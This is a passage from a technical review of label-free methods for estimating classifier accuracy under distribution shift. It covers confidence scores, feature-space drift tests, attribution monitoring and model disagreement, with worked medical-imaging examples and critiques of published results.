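| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 18.3 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
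| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 35.7 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

Calibration on source data helps a lot, but it does not fully carry over to the target data, since the errors in the second column are not near zero. After calibration, average confidence and DoC usually give similar results, as expected, because DoC corrects for overconfidence at the source and temperature scaling has already removed most of it. The satellite images are an exception, perhaps because a single temperature left a gap between source confidence and source accuracy.

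The last two rows come from a test in which the classes stay the same but their members change. For example, a network might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. ATC is still the best method there, but its average error of 14.5 points is too large to distinguish a network with 90% accuracy from one with 75%.

Garg and colleagues also use a simplified classifier to explain when ATC works. For example, suppose a network adds up two pieces of evidence. One is a real sign of the correct diagnosis, with a strength spread evenly between 1 and 5. The other is a marker, such as a hospital's stamp on the film, that has a fixed strength of 2 and usually points to the correct diagnosis but sometimes to the wrong one.

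When the marker is right, the total is at least 3 and the network is both correct and confident. When the marker misleads, the total is the sign's strength minus 2, so the network is wrong if the sign is weaker than 2, which happens on a quarter of these films. If "low confidence" means a total within 0.5 of zero, the network has low confidence when the sign is between 1.5 and 2.5, which also happens on a quarter of these films. ATC therefore gives the correct error rate however often the marker misleads. If the share of misleading markers rises from 20% to 60%, the true and estimated error rates both rise from 5% to 15%.

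Now suppose the signs of disease are fainter at the new hospital, with strengths between 1 and 2.2, and the marker is misleading on 60% of films. The network is wrong on 83% of those films, but only 58% of them fall below the confidence threshold. The true error across all films is 50%, but ATC's estimate is 35%. Garg and colleagues note that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the real signal shrinks.

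### Scores from the whole table of predictions

The methods above use one number per input, but the model's full output is an n × k table of probabilities, with a row for each input and a column for each class. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* that dispersity, the spread of predictions across classes, provides information that confidence does not. Under a shift, a network's features often collapse into a few clusters, and the network assigns most inputs to a few classes, sometimes with very high confidence.

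Their score is the nuclear norm of the table P, the sum of its singular values. These measure how much of the table lies along each of several independent directions, so a table whose rows are all alike has only one that isn't zero. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a score of at most 1:

score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n)

Four films and two classes are enough to see what it does:

| Predictions on four films | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
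|---|---|---|
| Two certain "pneumonia", two certain "no pneumonia" | 100% | 1.00 |
| Same split, each answer with 90% confidence | 90% | 0.90 |
| Four certain "no pneumonia" | 100% | 0.71 |
| Four answers of 50% each way | 50% | 0.50 |

Average confidence is the same in the first and third rows, but the nuclear norm is lower in the third because the model puts all four patients in one class. The lower norm is useful if that is a mistake, but the four patients may all be healthy. Moving a perfect and fully confident classifier from Mount Sinai to NIH would lower its nuclear norm score from 0.99 to 0.78, only because pneumonia is rarer at NIH.

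MaNo, the method of Xie and colleagues, is also computed from the whole table, but it does not measure spread. It raises every entry to the fourth power, averages them, and takes the fourth root:

MaNo = ( (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ⁴ )^(1/4)

Taking fourth powers gives large entries more weight, so confident rows raise the score. It doesn't matter which class a row is confident in, so the first and third rows of the table above both get 0.84. Xie and colleagues prove that the score depends only on the average of an entropy, which measures how evenly each row is spread across the classes.

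MaNo computes the entries q from the logits differently. The exponential in the softmax magnifies errors in the logits, so MaNo replaces exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2 when the predictions in a batch are, on average, fairly close to uniform, and keeps the softmax otherwise. With the replacement, logits of 6 and 0 give the first class 96% instead of 99.8%. The rule for choosing between the two formulas uses no labels either, so a network that is confidently wrong on the whole batch keeps its full softmax confidence. The replacement can also give a large weight to a class with a very negative logit, since a logit of −6 gives 13 while a logit of 2 gives only 5.

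Gradient scores instead treat the model's own answers as labels and compute how much a training step would change the weights. A large change suggests that the answers fit the model badly. For the last layer, the change from one input is its feature vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the assumed label. If a two-class network answers "pneumonia" with 90% confidence, the differences are −0.1 and 0.1, and at 60% they are −0.4 and 0.4. A gradient score therefore combines lack of confidence with the size of the features. The spread of predictions across classes affects the score only indirectly, because contributions from different inputs can add up or cancel.

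### The 2025 comparison

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve scores, none of them gradient scores, on two tasks. In the first, they measured how well each score tracked a fixed model's accuracy across many unlabelled test sets. The ImageNet-C benchmark, for example, supplies 95 sets by applying 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, to the same photos at five strengths. They report R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to the score explains. In the second, they measured how well each score ranked many models by performance on one unlabelled test set, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for a perfect ordering. One of these test sets consists of tumour slides from the WILDS benchmark.

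| Score | CIFAR-10 (R²) | CUB-200 birds (R²) | ImageNet-C (R²) | ImageNet-3D (R²) | Ranking 45 tumour classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.876 | 0.956 | 0.192 |
| DoC | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.953 | 0.046 |
| ATC | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.934 | 0.175 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.772 |

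The nuclear norm is the most consistent of these. ATC beats it on ImageNet-3D, where the damage mimics effects such as fog and camera motion, and is marginally better at ranking ImageNet models (0.942 against 0.935). ATC's success on photos did not carry over to the tumour slides, however, where it ranks models barely better than chance and would have been little help in choosing a classifier.

The comparison gives correlations, not errors in percentage points. If true accuracy varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.98 would leave a typical error of about 3 points, and an R² of 0.77 would leave almost 10. Even these estimates require a fitted line, which takes test sets with known accuracy. Deng and colleagues fit the line on damaged copies of labelled images, which keep their labels, and find that natural test sets mostly fall near the same line for the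 nuclear norm.

The line may not hold for other kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues fitted a line for DoC on familiar kinds of animal and applied it to new kinds, which reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any fitting.

The results for the weaker scores are also less stable than the table suggests. For the ConvNeXt network on ImageNet-C, ATC has an R² of 0.409 in the 2025 comparison but 0.888 in the 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues, possibly because the two used different trained weights. The nuclear norm's R² is 0.967 in both.

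Class imbalance is the nuclear norm's main weakness. Deng and colleagues built test sets in which the rarest class was between 0.1 and 0.8 times as common as the most frequent one. Scores that combine confidence with spread remained reliable down to a ratio of about 0.4 and then deteriorated, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable at every ratio. In the pneumonia data, the ratio of positive to negative films is 0.52 at Mount Sinai but 0.012 at NIH, which is far below the lowest ratio they tested. Scores based on spread alone can even be negatively correlated with performance. On wildlife photos with very uneven classes, the rank correlation for the entropy of the predicted classes was −0.415, so models with more varied predictions tended to perform worse.

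### Why calibration does not carry over

Even pure covariate shift can break calibration. Suppose a network's confidences have the same distribution on films of adults and of children, with a mean of 80%, but it is right on 95% of the adults and 65% of the children. If the source data contain equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is also 80%. At a hospital where 90% of the patients are children and the relation between film and diagnosis is the same, accuracy is 68%. The distribution of confidences is unchanged, so average confidence, DoC and ATC all still give 80%. Calibration on the source data guaranteed only that the network's underconfidence on adults and overconfidence on children cancelled in the source mix.

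A network whose confidence equalled its true probability of being correct on every input would not have this problem. But temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it cannot raise confidence for one group of inputs while lowering it for another.

A second cause is noise. Suppose a patient is ill when the sum of a blood value and an unmeasured factor exceeds zero, and both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The best possible model predicts "ill" when the blood value is positive, and it is more confident the further the value is from zero. It is perfectly calibrated, with a mean confidence and an accuracy of 75%. If a cheaper instrument then adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 to the blood value, the readings become more extreme and the model's mean confidence rises to 80%. DoC would therefore estimate a 5-point improvement in accuracy, although accuracy actually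 falls by 8 points, to 67%.

Zafar and colleagues simulate drift in a similar way, adding random noise to the model's inputs and leaving the labels unchanged. They call the result covariate drift, but the noise also makes each reading less informative about the label, so P(Y | X) changes too.

The softmax itself is a third cause. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on, whatever the input. Weiss and Tonella give the example of a digit recogniser that receives the Roman numeral IV. The correct answer is 4, but a network trained without Roman numerals has no basis for choosing it and must still divide 100% among ten digits. Unusual inputs can also produce large feature values. Doubling every feature roughly doubles the logits, so two logits of 3 and 1 become 6 and 2, and the confidence rises from 88% to 98% without any new evidence.

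Label shift and concept shift break calibration too, and concept shift can do so without changing a single confidence.

### A monitor on Telegram and Reddit

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, followed this problem over time. They trained a text classifier on 4,000 Telegram messages from January 2026 to predict whether a message would be in the most or least forwarded third, then ran it unchanged on messages from later months. They did the same with a second classifier, which predicted the popularity of Reddit posts about climate, starting in 2019. Both classifiers are logistic regressions, much simpler than deep networks, but they also produce probabilities, so the estimates work the same way.

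Their monitor includes mean uncertainty, which is 1 minus the mean confidence. This is average confidence's estimate of the error rate. The last column below applies the DoC formula to the same figures:

| Period | Mean uncertainty | True error | Error estimated by DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Telegram, February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 0.154 |
| Telegram, March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 0.169 |
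| Telegram, April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 0.164 |
| Telegram, May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 0.164 |
| Reddit, 2019 | 0.241 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Reddit, 2020 | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.167 |
| Reddit, 2021 | 0.263 | 0.318 | 0.175 |
| Reddit, 2022 | 0.268 | 0.339 | 0.180 |
| Reddit, 2023 | 0.268 | 0.345 | 0.180 |

Between March and May, mean uncertainty on Telegram fell from 0.247 to 0.242, while the true error rose from 0.275 to 0.346. Anyone monitoring uncertainty would have concluded that the classifier had stabilised or slightly improved. Over the same period, the share of answers that were confident but wrong rose from 5.7% to 10.3%.

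DoC does worse than average confidence here. The Telegram classifier was underconfident in January, with an estimated error of 21% and a true error of 13%. DoC assumes this underconfidence persists, but by May the classifier was overconfident, and DoC's error estimate was 18 points too low.

Shakhovska and colleagues read the same data in the monitor's favour. They report rank correlations between monitor and true error of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit, and conclude that the monitor "anticipates silent failure". (Their text describes a monitor that combines three signals, but the table behind these correlations lists mean uncertainty alone.)

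I think the correlations are much weaker evidence than they look. Each is computed from only five periods. If the monitor's values were in random order, a correlation of at least 0.60 would occur 17.5% of the time, and one of at least 0.90 about 4% of the time. The true error also rose in every period in both datasets, so any quantity that increased steadily over time would have a rank correlation of 1 with it. A correlation of exactly 0.60 results if the unrounded Telegram value was slightly lower in May than in April. In that case, the monitor ranked the last three months in the reverse of their true order, and the whole correlation comes from the low values in January and February.

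The errors that DoC's estimates start from may also be too low, because some test messages may also have been training messages. The researchers tuned sets of possible answers to contain the right one 90% of the time, but in January and in 2019 the sets contained it about 95% of the time. The excess grew with the number of training examples, as would happen if the test and training messages overlapped. The comparison between March and May does not depend on whether they did.

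The data do not show why the errors rose. Telegram in wartime probably had both a covariate shift, as new topics appeared, and a concept shift, as readers changed what they chose to forward.

The classifiers' uncertainty was still useful for choosing which messages to leave unclassified. When Shakhovska and colleagues kept only the 70% of Telegram messages with the lowest estimated risk, the error rate fell from 0.29 to 0.23, and keeping only 50% lowered it to 0.19. Confidence was less useful when an input was corrupted. The researchers also tested a system that combined the text of Reddit posts with data about the posts' authors and communities. When they corrupted the text, weighting the two inputs by confidence gave an error of 0.45, the same as weighting them equally, because the text classifier remained confident when it was wrong.

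### When a confidence-based estimate is justified

These methods are best justified when P(Y | X) is stable, deployment inputs resemble source inputs, and calibration holds within the groups whose shares may change. A hospital can partly check the last two conditions in advance. It can use the labelled source films it already has to compare confidence with accuracy separately for adults and children, or for each scanner. If confidence is 15 points too low for one group and 15 points too high for the other, the hospital can calibrate confidence separately for each group, and a change in their shares will no longer distort the estimate.

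Only knowledge of the setting can justify assuming that P(Y | X) is stable. It is reasonable to expect a fracture to look the same on an X-ray next year, but much less reasonable to expect a stable relationship between labels and the messages people forward during a war. A confidence-based estimate for those messages should carry little weight until someone labels recent ones.

Labelled data from past shifts can show roughly how large the errors in estimated accuracy are. If a hospital has labelled films from its last three scanner changes, it can hide the labels, compute ATC on each set, and compare the estimates with the true accuracies. If the estimates were off by 2, 3 and 9 points, those errors would be a better guide to the next scanner change than an average error measured on photographs and product reviews. They would be of little use for predicting the error after a change in diagnostic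 guidelines.

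## Comparing deployment inputs with training data in feature space

A network can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Another group of methods therefore ignores the network's output and measures how far the input lies from the training data.

### From pixels to a feature vector

A chest X-ray at a resolution of 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixel values. Comparing films pixel by pixel works badly, because moving a film two pixels to the left changes most of the values but not the diagnosis. The comparison usually takes place inside the network instead. Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer (2022), in *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring*, divide a classifier into an encoder h, which turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), and a head, which turns that list into an answer. The list is the feature vector. In DenseNet-121, a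 common network for chest X-rays, it has 1,024 entries. The head is typically a single linear step,

z = W·h(x) + b

where W has a row of weights for each class and z contains the logits.

Training tends to bring inputs of the same class together in feature space. In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) assigned test photos from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to the closest class in feature space. The distance to a class was the distance to the nearest weighted average of its training features. This rule doesn't use the network's head, but it classified 94.35% of the photos correctly, compared with 94.37% for the network itself.

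An input's position in feature space can also show that it is far from the training data when the model's confidence does not. A linear head divides the whole space among the classes, so confidence can be close to 100% even in regions with no training data.

### Scoring one input

The Mahalanobis score starts from the mean μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ_c of the training features in each class c. The score of a new input is

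d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class mean. The covariance matrix extends this to many features by measuring differences relative to how much the class varies in each direction, so a difference of 3 counts for more in a direction where the class varies little than in one where it varies a lot.

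A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input's features to the closest stored training feature. It works for classes of any shape, but a single stray training example gives low scores to all inputs near it, making them appear similar to the training data.

Bhaskhar and colleagues multiply a Mahalanobis score by a score based on the angle between feature vectors. The combined score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.771 for brain recordings (EEGs) and 0.739 for spoken words. For images, they report 0.841 in the abstract and 0.814 in the introduction. They report a gain of about 0.1 over earlier scores.

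These figures measure how well the score identifies unfamiliar inputs, which is sometimes the same as identifying errors. One image test gives photos of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles. No answer can be right, so every unfamiliar input is also an error. In the EEG test, however, the network learned to detect seizures in patients aged 20 to 60, and recordings from patients under 20 count as unfamiliar whether or not it detects their seizures.

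### Comparing two batches

A single unusual input is weak evidence that conditions have changed. A two-sample test instead compares a batch of deployment inputs with a batch of source inputs. Its null hypothesis is that both batches come from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two batches one feature at a time. For each batch, it computes the share of inputs at or below each value of the feature, and the test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. With 100 inputs in each batch, a difference above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level. Testing 1,024 features separately at that level would produce about 51 false alarms on average if nothing had changed. The usual correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which makes small changes harder to detect.

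Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It requires a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average k within source + average k within deployment − 2 × average k between them

If the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.4. If both batches come from the same distribution, the three averages agree apart from sampling noise. To estimate this noise, an analyst pools the two batches, splits the pool at random and recomputes the statistic, say 999 times. If 4 of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original batches did, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005.

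*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in several image datasets. Two-sample tests worked best when a pre-trained classifier first reduced each image to a few numbers. This result helped make the approach standard. The title refers to the hope that software would give a warning when its inputs change, since machine-learning systems tend to fail without one.

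### The larger shift can be the harmless one

In a simple example, a classifier has two features. The first has a mean of −1 in the negative class and +1 in the positive class, and the second has a mean of 0 in both. Within each class, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classes are equally common, and the classifier predicts "positive" whenever the first feature is above zero. The first feature's mean in each class is two standard deviations from this cut-off, so the accuracy is 97.7%.

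In deployment, one of the features moves by a fixed amount for every input, as it would if an instrument started adding a constant to its readings:

| Change | Distance moved | Largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 97.7% |
| Second feature + 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 97.7% |
| First feature + 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 75% |
| First feature + 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 51% |

The largest shift is in the second feature, and it is harmless because the classifier gives that feature no weight. A shift of only 1 in the first feature puts the average negative case exactly on the cut-off, so the classifier gets half the negative cases wrong. Rescaling the features would not help, since both have the same spread within each class.

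Scores for single inputs can be even more misleading. In the last row, the negative cases have moved to exactly where the positive cases used to be, so they look familiar, but the model gets 97.7% of them wrong. The positive cases have moved to +3, beyond anything in the source data, and the model gets nearly all of them right. Suppose a monitor flags every input more than three standard deviations from the nearest class mean. It would flag about 1% of the source data, but here it would flag about 87% of the positive cases and about 1% of the negative ones.

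### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used an MMD test to monitor a classifier that identifies 14 findings in chest X-rays. Their data were 239,235 X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The test used the classifier's outputs together with features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it.

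The test detected the start of the first wave and its end, though with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly the same. Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance is a poor way to detect drift. It also follows that detecting drift is a poor way to monitor performance, since an alarm went off while measured performance was stable. But the AUC may not capture all the harm, because COVID-19 was presumably not one of the 14 findings, and a stable average would not show whether the classifier called the lungs of COVID patients normal.

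They then artificially changed the mix of patients, with 4,000 films in each batch. Their test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%, a difference they could not explain. When they changed the mix of hospital sites, the performance measures averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, although the scores for individual findings changed more.

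Batch size mattered a great deal. Adding male patients to batches of 500 films never brought the p-value below 0.1. With batches of 4,000, it fell below 0.05, but only after a 40% increase in male patients. A small clinic may take months to produce 4,000 films.

### Feature changes that never reach the output

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested directly whether feature alarms track harm. They used two DenseNet-121 networks and five findings. Five outputs can depend on at most five directions in the 1,024-dimensional feature space, so the features can move in the other 1,019 directions without changing these outputs. For any change v, the part with no effect is

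v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

where ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse of the matrix. A change in a random direction would have, on average, only 5/1,024 of its squared length, about 0.5%, in the directions that affect the outputs.

The strictest version of the experiment reproduced the harmless shift from the two-feature example in real networks. It moved the features while keeping all 18 of each network's outputs the same to about 13 decimal places. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six trials, and a monitor of the five logits raised none.

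They also altered the films in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these cases and the logit monitor in 52%. They measured harm by the rise in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The shift in the average output probabilities predicted harm best. Neither feature-based signal predicted harm better than guessing the average harm from other types of alteration.

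However, the ranking depended on the definition of harm. A feature-based MMD best predicted losses in AUC and in F1 (a score that combines precision and sensitivity). The classifiers were also weak, since neither reached the researchers' minimum average AUC of 0.75. The six-trial result doesn't depend on the classifiers' quality, because it follows from the algebra, and the researchers found the same pattern in two newer architectures.

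### Feature collapse

A feature monitor can also miss a change because the network has already discarded it. This is called feature collapse, where inputs that differ in a way that matters end up with nearly the same feature vector.

Suppose the two features of the earlier example are raw measurements and the encoder keeps only the first, since the second didn't help to separate the classes in training. A new form of the disease then appears that affects only the second measurement. A typical patient with this form has a first value of −1 and a second value of 5. The feature vector is −1, the centre of the negative class. The classifier labels the patient negative with high confidence, and every distance in feature space is ordinary, even though the patient's raw measurements are 10 standard deviations from the nearest class mean.

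Kore and colleagues' autoencoder offers some protection because its features have to retain enough of the image to reconstruct it, including information the classifier may not use. Retaining that extra information also makes alarms about harmless changes more likely.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes a test for feature collapse. Engineers withhold a section of the training data, train the network on the rest, and check that the withheld inputs do not collapse onto the features of the data used for training. A pass is weaker evidence about kinds of input that nobody thought to withhold than about the withheld section.

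Valentin also discusses bi-Lipschitz constraints, which require that, for constants a and b above zero,

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

The left-hand side prevents different inputs from getting the same features. It also forces the features to preserve large but medically irrelevant differences between images, which brings back the problem with pixels. No continuous encoder that reduces 50,176 pixel values to 1,024 features can satisfy the left-hand side for every pair of possible images. At best, it holds for the much smaller set of images that occur in practice.

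### Predicting accuracy from distance

The distance between a deployment set and the training data does not directly give a classifier's accuracy, so Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, use regression to predict accuracy from distance. Their method, AutoEval, starts with a labelled set of source images and makes many altered copies of it, with new backgrounds, rotations, colours and so on. The labels still apply to the altered images, so the classifier's accuracy on each copy is known. They then measure each copy's distance from the training data and fit a function from distance to accuracy. For an unlabelled deployment set, they compute the distance and use the function to predict accuracy.

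Their distance is the Fréchet distance, which combines the difference between the mean feature vectors with the difference between the covariance matrices:

FD = ‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_sΣ_t)^½)

Across the altered sets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. They compared a straight line fitted to the distance with a small neural network that also received the mean and a summary of the covariance. The table gives accuracies in percent for a digit classifier (first two rows) and a photo classifier:

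| Unlabelled test set | True accuracy | Predicted by line | Predicted by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS handwritten digits | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal photos | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech photos | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet photos | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

Caltech is a natural example of a large harmless shift. Its photos show one clear object against a simple background, so they are easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered training photos. The line therefore underestimates the accuracy by almost 14 points. The neural network does better because its input also includes the direction of the shift. If the altered sets include shifts in harmless directions, the network can learn that those directions are harmless.

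Deng and Zheng's claim that regression predicts accuracy better than counting confident answers holds for the digits but not for the photos. On the photos, counting answers with at least 70% confidence had a typical error of 1.5 points, against 3.0 for the neural network. But the same rule was off by 18 points on the digits, and nobody could have known in advance where it would work.

The regression depends on the altered sets resembling the real shift. All the alterations preserve the labels, so none represents a change in the correct answers. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that if the deployment data had entirely different classes, the method would still output an incorrect accuracy estimate.

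SafeML, a related method, measures the distance between the cumulative distributions of the deployment inputs and the training data, using measures such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap. It triggers a fallback, such as a human operator, when the distance exceeds a threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator to work out how to choose the threshold and the batch size. For their nearest-neighbour classifier, the average gap from the training data was 0.083 for wrongly classified points and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. They calculated that a batch of 120 frames, or four seconds of driving, was large enough.

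The separation would be worse in use, where right and wrong answers arrive mixed together. If a tenth of the points in a batch were misclassified, the gap for the whole batch would be at most 0.9 × 0.019 + 0.1 × 0.083, or just under 0.026. The standard deviation for correct points alone was 0.004, so even a gap of 0.026 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Farhad and colleagues tuned their thresholds on batches in which either 80% of the answers were right or none were, which leaves out the cases in between. The balance between true and false alarms was much worse for the simulated dangerous drivers than for moderate ones.

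AutoEval needs a new regression for every classifier. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with MetaEvaluator, which is trained on many reference models at once. Its inputs are three feature distances (Fréchet, Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein) and 512 numbers that represent the model under evaluation. For a new model, only those 512 numbers need fitting, which takes a minute or two. The fitting uses labelled data on which the new model's accuracy is known, so the method is "label-free" only for the deployment set.

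The average error was 3.8 points on five unseen image classifiers, compared with 11.8 for AutoEval and 17.5 for ATC. On models that translate questions into database queries, it was 3.7 points, compared with 12.0 for AutoEval. The error depends heavily on how well the reference pool covers the new models. It was 3.1 points when the pool included at least three-quarters of the test architectures and 7.5 when it included fewer than a quarter.

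The comparison needs some caution because ATC's error here is larger than the 14.5 points that Garg and colleagues found on new kinds of animal, their hardest case in the comparison above. Either these shifts are unusually difficult or the older methods were at a disadvantage. The paper also miscalculates the average error for the ensemble method of Chen and colleagues. It gives 11.3 points, but the five errors behind that figure lie between 9.3 and 10.6 and average 10.1, which puts the method just ahead of a nearest-neighbour baseline (10.2) instead of behind it. The correction does not affect MetaEvaluator's lead.

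### One shift with two possible causes

Better distance measures can't solve every problem with these predictions, because the same change in the features can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service whose model predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded activity falls, customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. But a database fault may instead have replaced many activity counts with zeros, with customers as loyal as before.

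They simulated both causes and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. Importance weighting is the reweighting of source cases used under covariate shift, so it suits a real change in behaviour. Optimal transport pairs each current record with a source record and borrows its label, which suits a recording fault. The table shows the average error on F1's scale from 0 to 1:

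| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method outperforms the assumption of no change only when its assumption about the cause is correct. When both causes were present, assuming no change worked best. Leest and colleagues note that engineers often monitor feature drift as a proxy for performance, although earlier studies found only a weak correlation between the two. Their remedy is to instrument the data pipeline so that a failed database operation leaves its own record.

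### Monitoring feature attributions

If a monitor raises too many alarms about features that the model barely uses, one solution is to monitor how much each feature contributes to the output. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calls a change in these contributions "explanation shift". The contributions are usually Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its actual value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, it is simply

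contribution of feature j = w_j × (x_j − average x_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight. Mougan Navarro's detector trains a second classifier to distinguish the contributions on source data from those on new data. If it succeeds better than chance, they have changed.

In the two-feature example, the second feature has zero weight, so moving it by 5 leaves its contribution at zero. Moving the first feature by 1 changes its contribution for every input. The detector would therefore flag the harmful shift but not the harmless one. Mougan Navarro reports that, on synthetic and real tabular data, attributions indicate changes in model behaviour more sensitively than distribution shifts alone.

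A change in what the model does can improve its accuracy. If the class means moved apart to −2 and +2, the contributions would change a great deal and the accuracy would rise to 99.997%. Contributions can also change while the output stays the same. If a model adds two features, and one rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, both contributions change but their sum stays the same. A concept shift with unchanged inputs would not change any contribution. Kore and colleagues also cite a growing body of statistical work that disputes the use of Shapley values as explanations.

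### What a drift test does establish

A statistically significant drift test is good evidence that conditions have changed since engineers tested the model. A test with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, but the chance that it raises an alarm when accuracy has not fallen could be far higher. Running the test every week also increases the chance of at least one false alarm, unless the test corrects for repetition.

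A non-significant result is reassuring only to the extent that the test could have detected a change that matters. In principle, the total variation distance could limit the possible loss of accuracy. It is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event, including the event that the model's answer is right. If P(Y | X) is unchanged, accuracy therefore cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the input distributions, so a distance of 0.03 would limit the loss to 3 percentage points. But estimating this distance in a space of 1,024 features generally takes far more data than any hospital has, and a small Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap or MMD doesn't imply a small total variation distance.

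Drift tests are most useful when someone needs to know about the change itself. For example, a hospital that has validated a classifier only on adults needs to know if children's X-rays start to arrive, even before anyone knows how the classifier performs on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* uses control charts, a tool from factory quality control, to detect such changes. It simulates 60 days with 100 images a day and reports that the charts can detect a change from adult to paediatric chest X-rays.

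Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels. This saves money only if the alarms are selective. Badea and colleagues tested a feature monitor that responded to 97% of their image alterations. A hospital using a monitor like that would have to relabel after almost any change in image quality.

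## Disagreement between retrained versions of a model

Comparing the answers of several versions of a classifier comes closer to measuring accuracy than a drift test does, because two versions that give different answers for the same film can't both be right. A drift test responds to changes in the inputs, including those that don't affect accuracy.

Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different networks because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers, and computing it requires no labels.

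When two versions of a model disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 20% of films, their average error rate is at least 10%. The disagreement rate sets no upper limit on the error rate, because both versions could be wrong on every film where they agree.

### Two training runs disagree about as often as either errs

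*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate between two retrained networks is often close to their error rate. The paper tested networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Networks that also had separate training data had an error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%. In principle, two networks that each have an error of about 34% could disagree on anything from 0% to 68% of images.

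Nakkiran and Bansal had already reported the near-equality for networks trained on separate training sets. It is more surprising for networks trained on the same data, because one would expect them to make mostly the same mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues explain it by the calibration of the ensemble, meaning the whole collection of possible training runs. Take all the films that 70% of runs label "pneumonia" and 30% label "no pneumonia". The ensemble is calibrated on these films if 70% of them do show pneumonia. Two random runs then disagree with probability

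0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

One random run's error rate is also 42%, because it is wrong 30% of the time on the 70% of films with pneumonia and 70% of the time on the 30% without it. For a split of q to 1 − q, the disagreement and error rates are both 2q(1 − q), so they are equal over all films if the ensemble is calibrated at every split.

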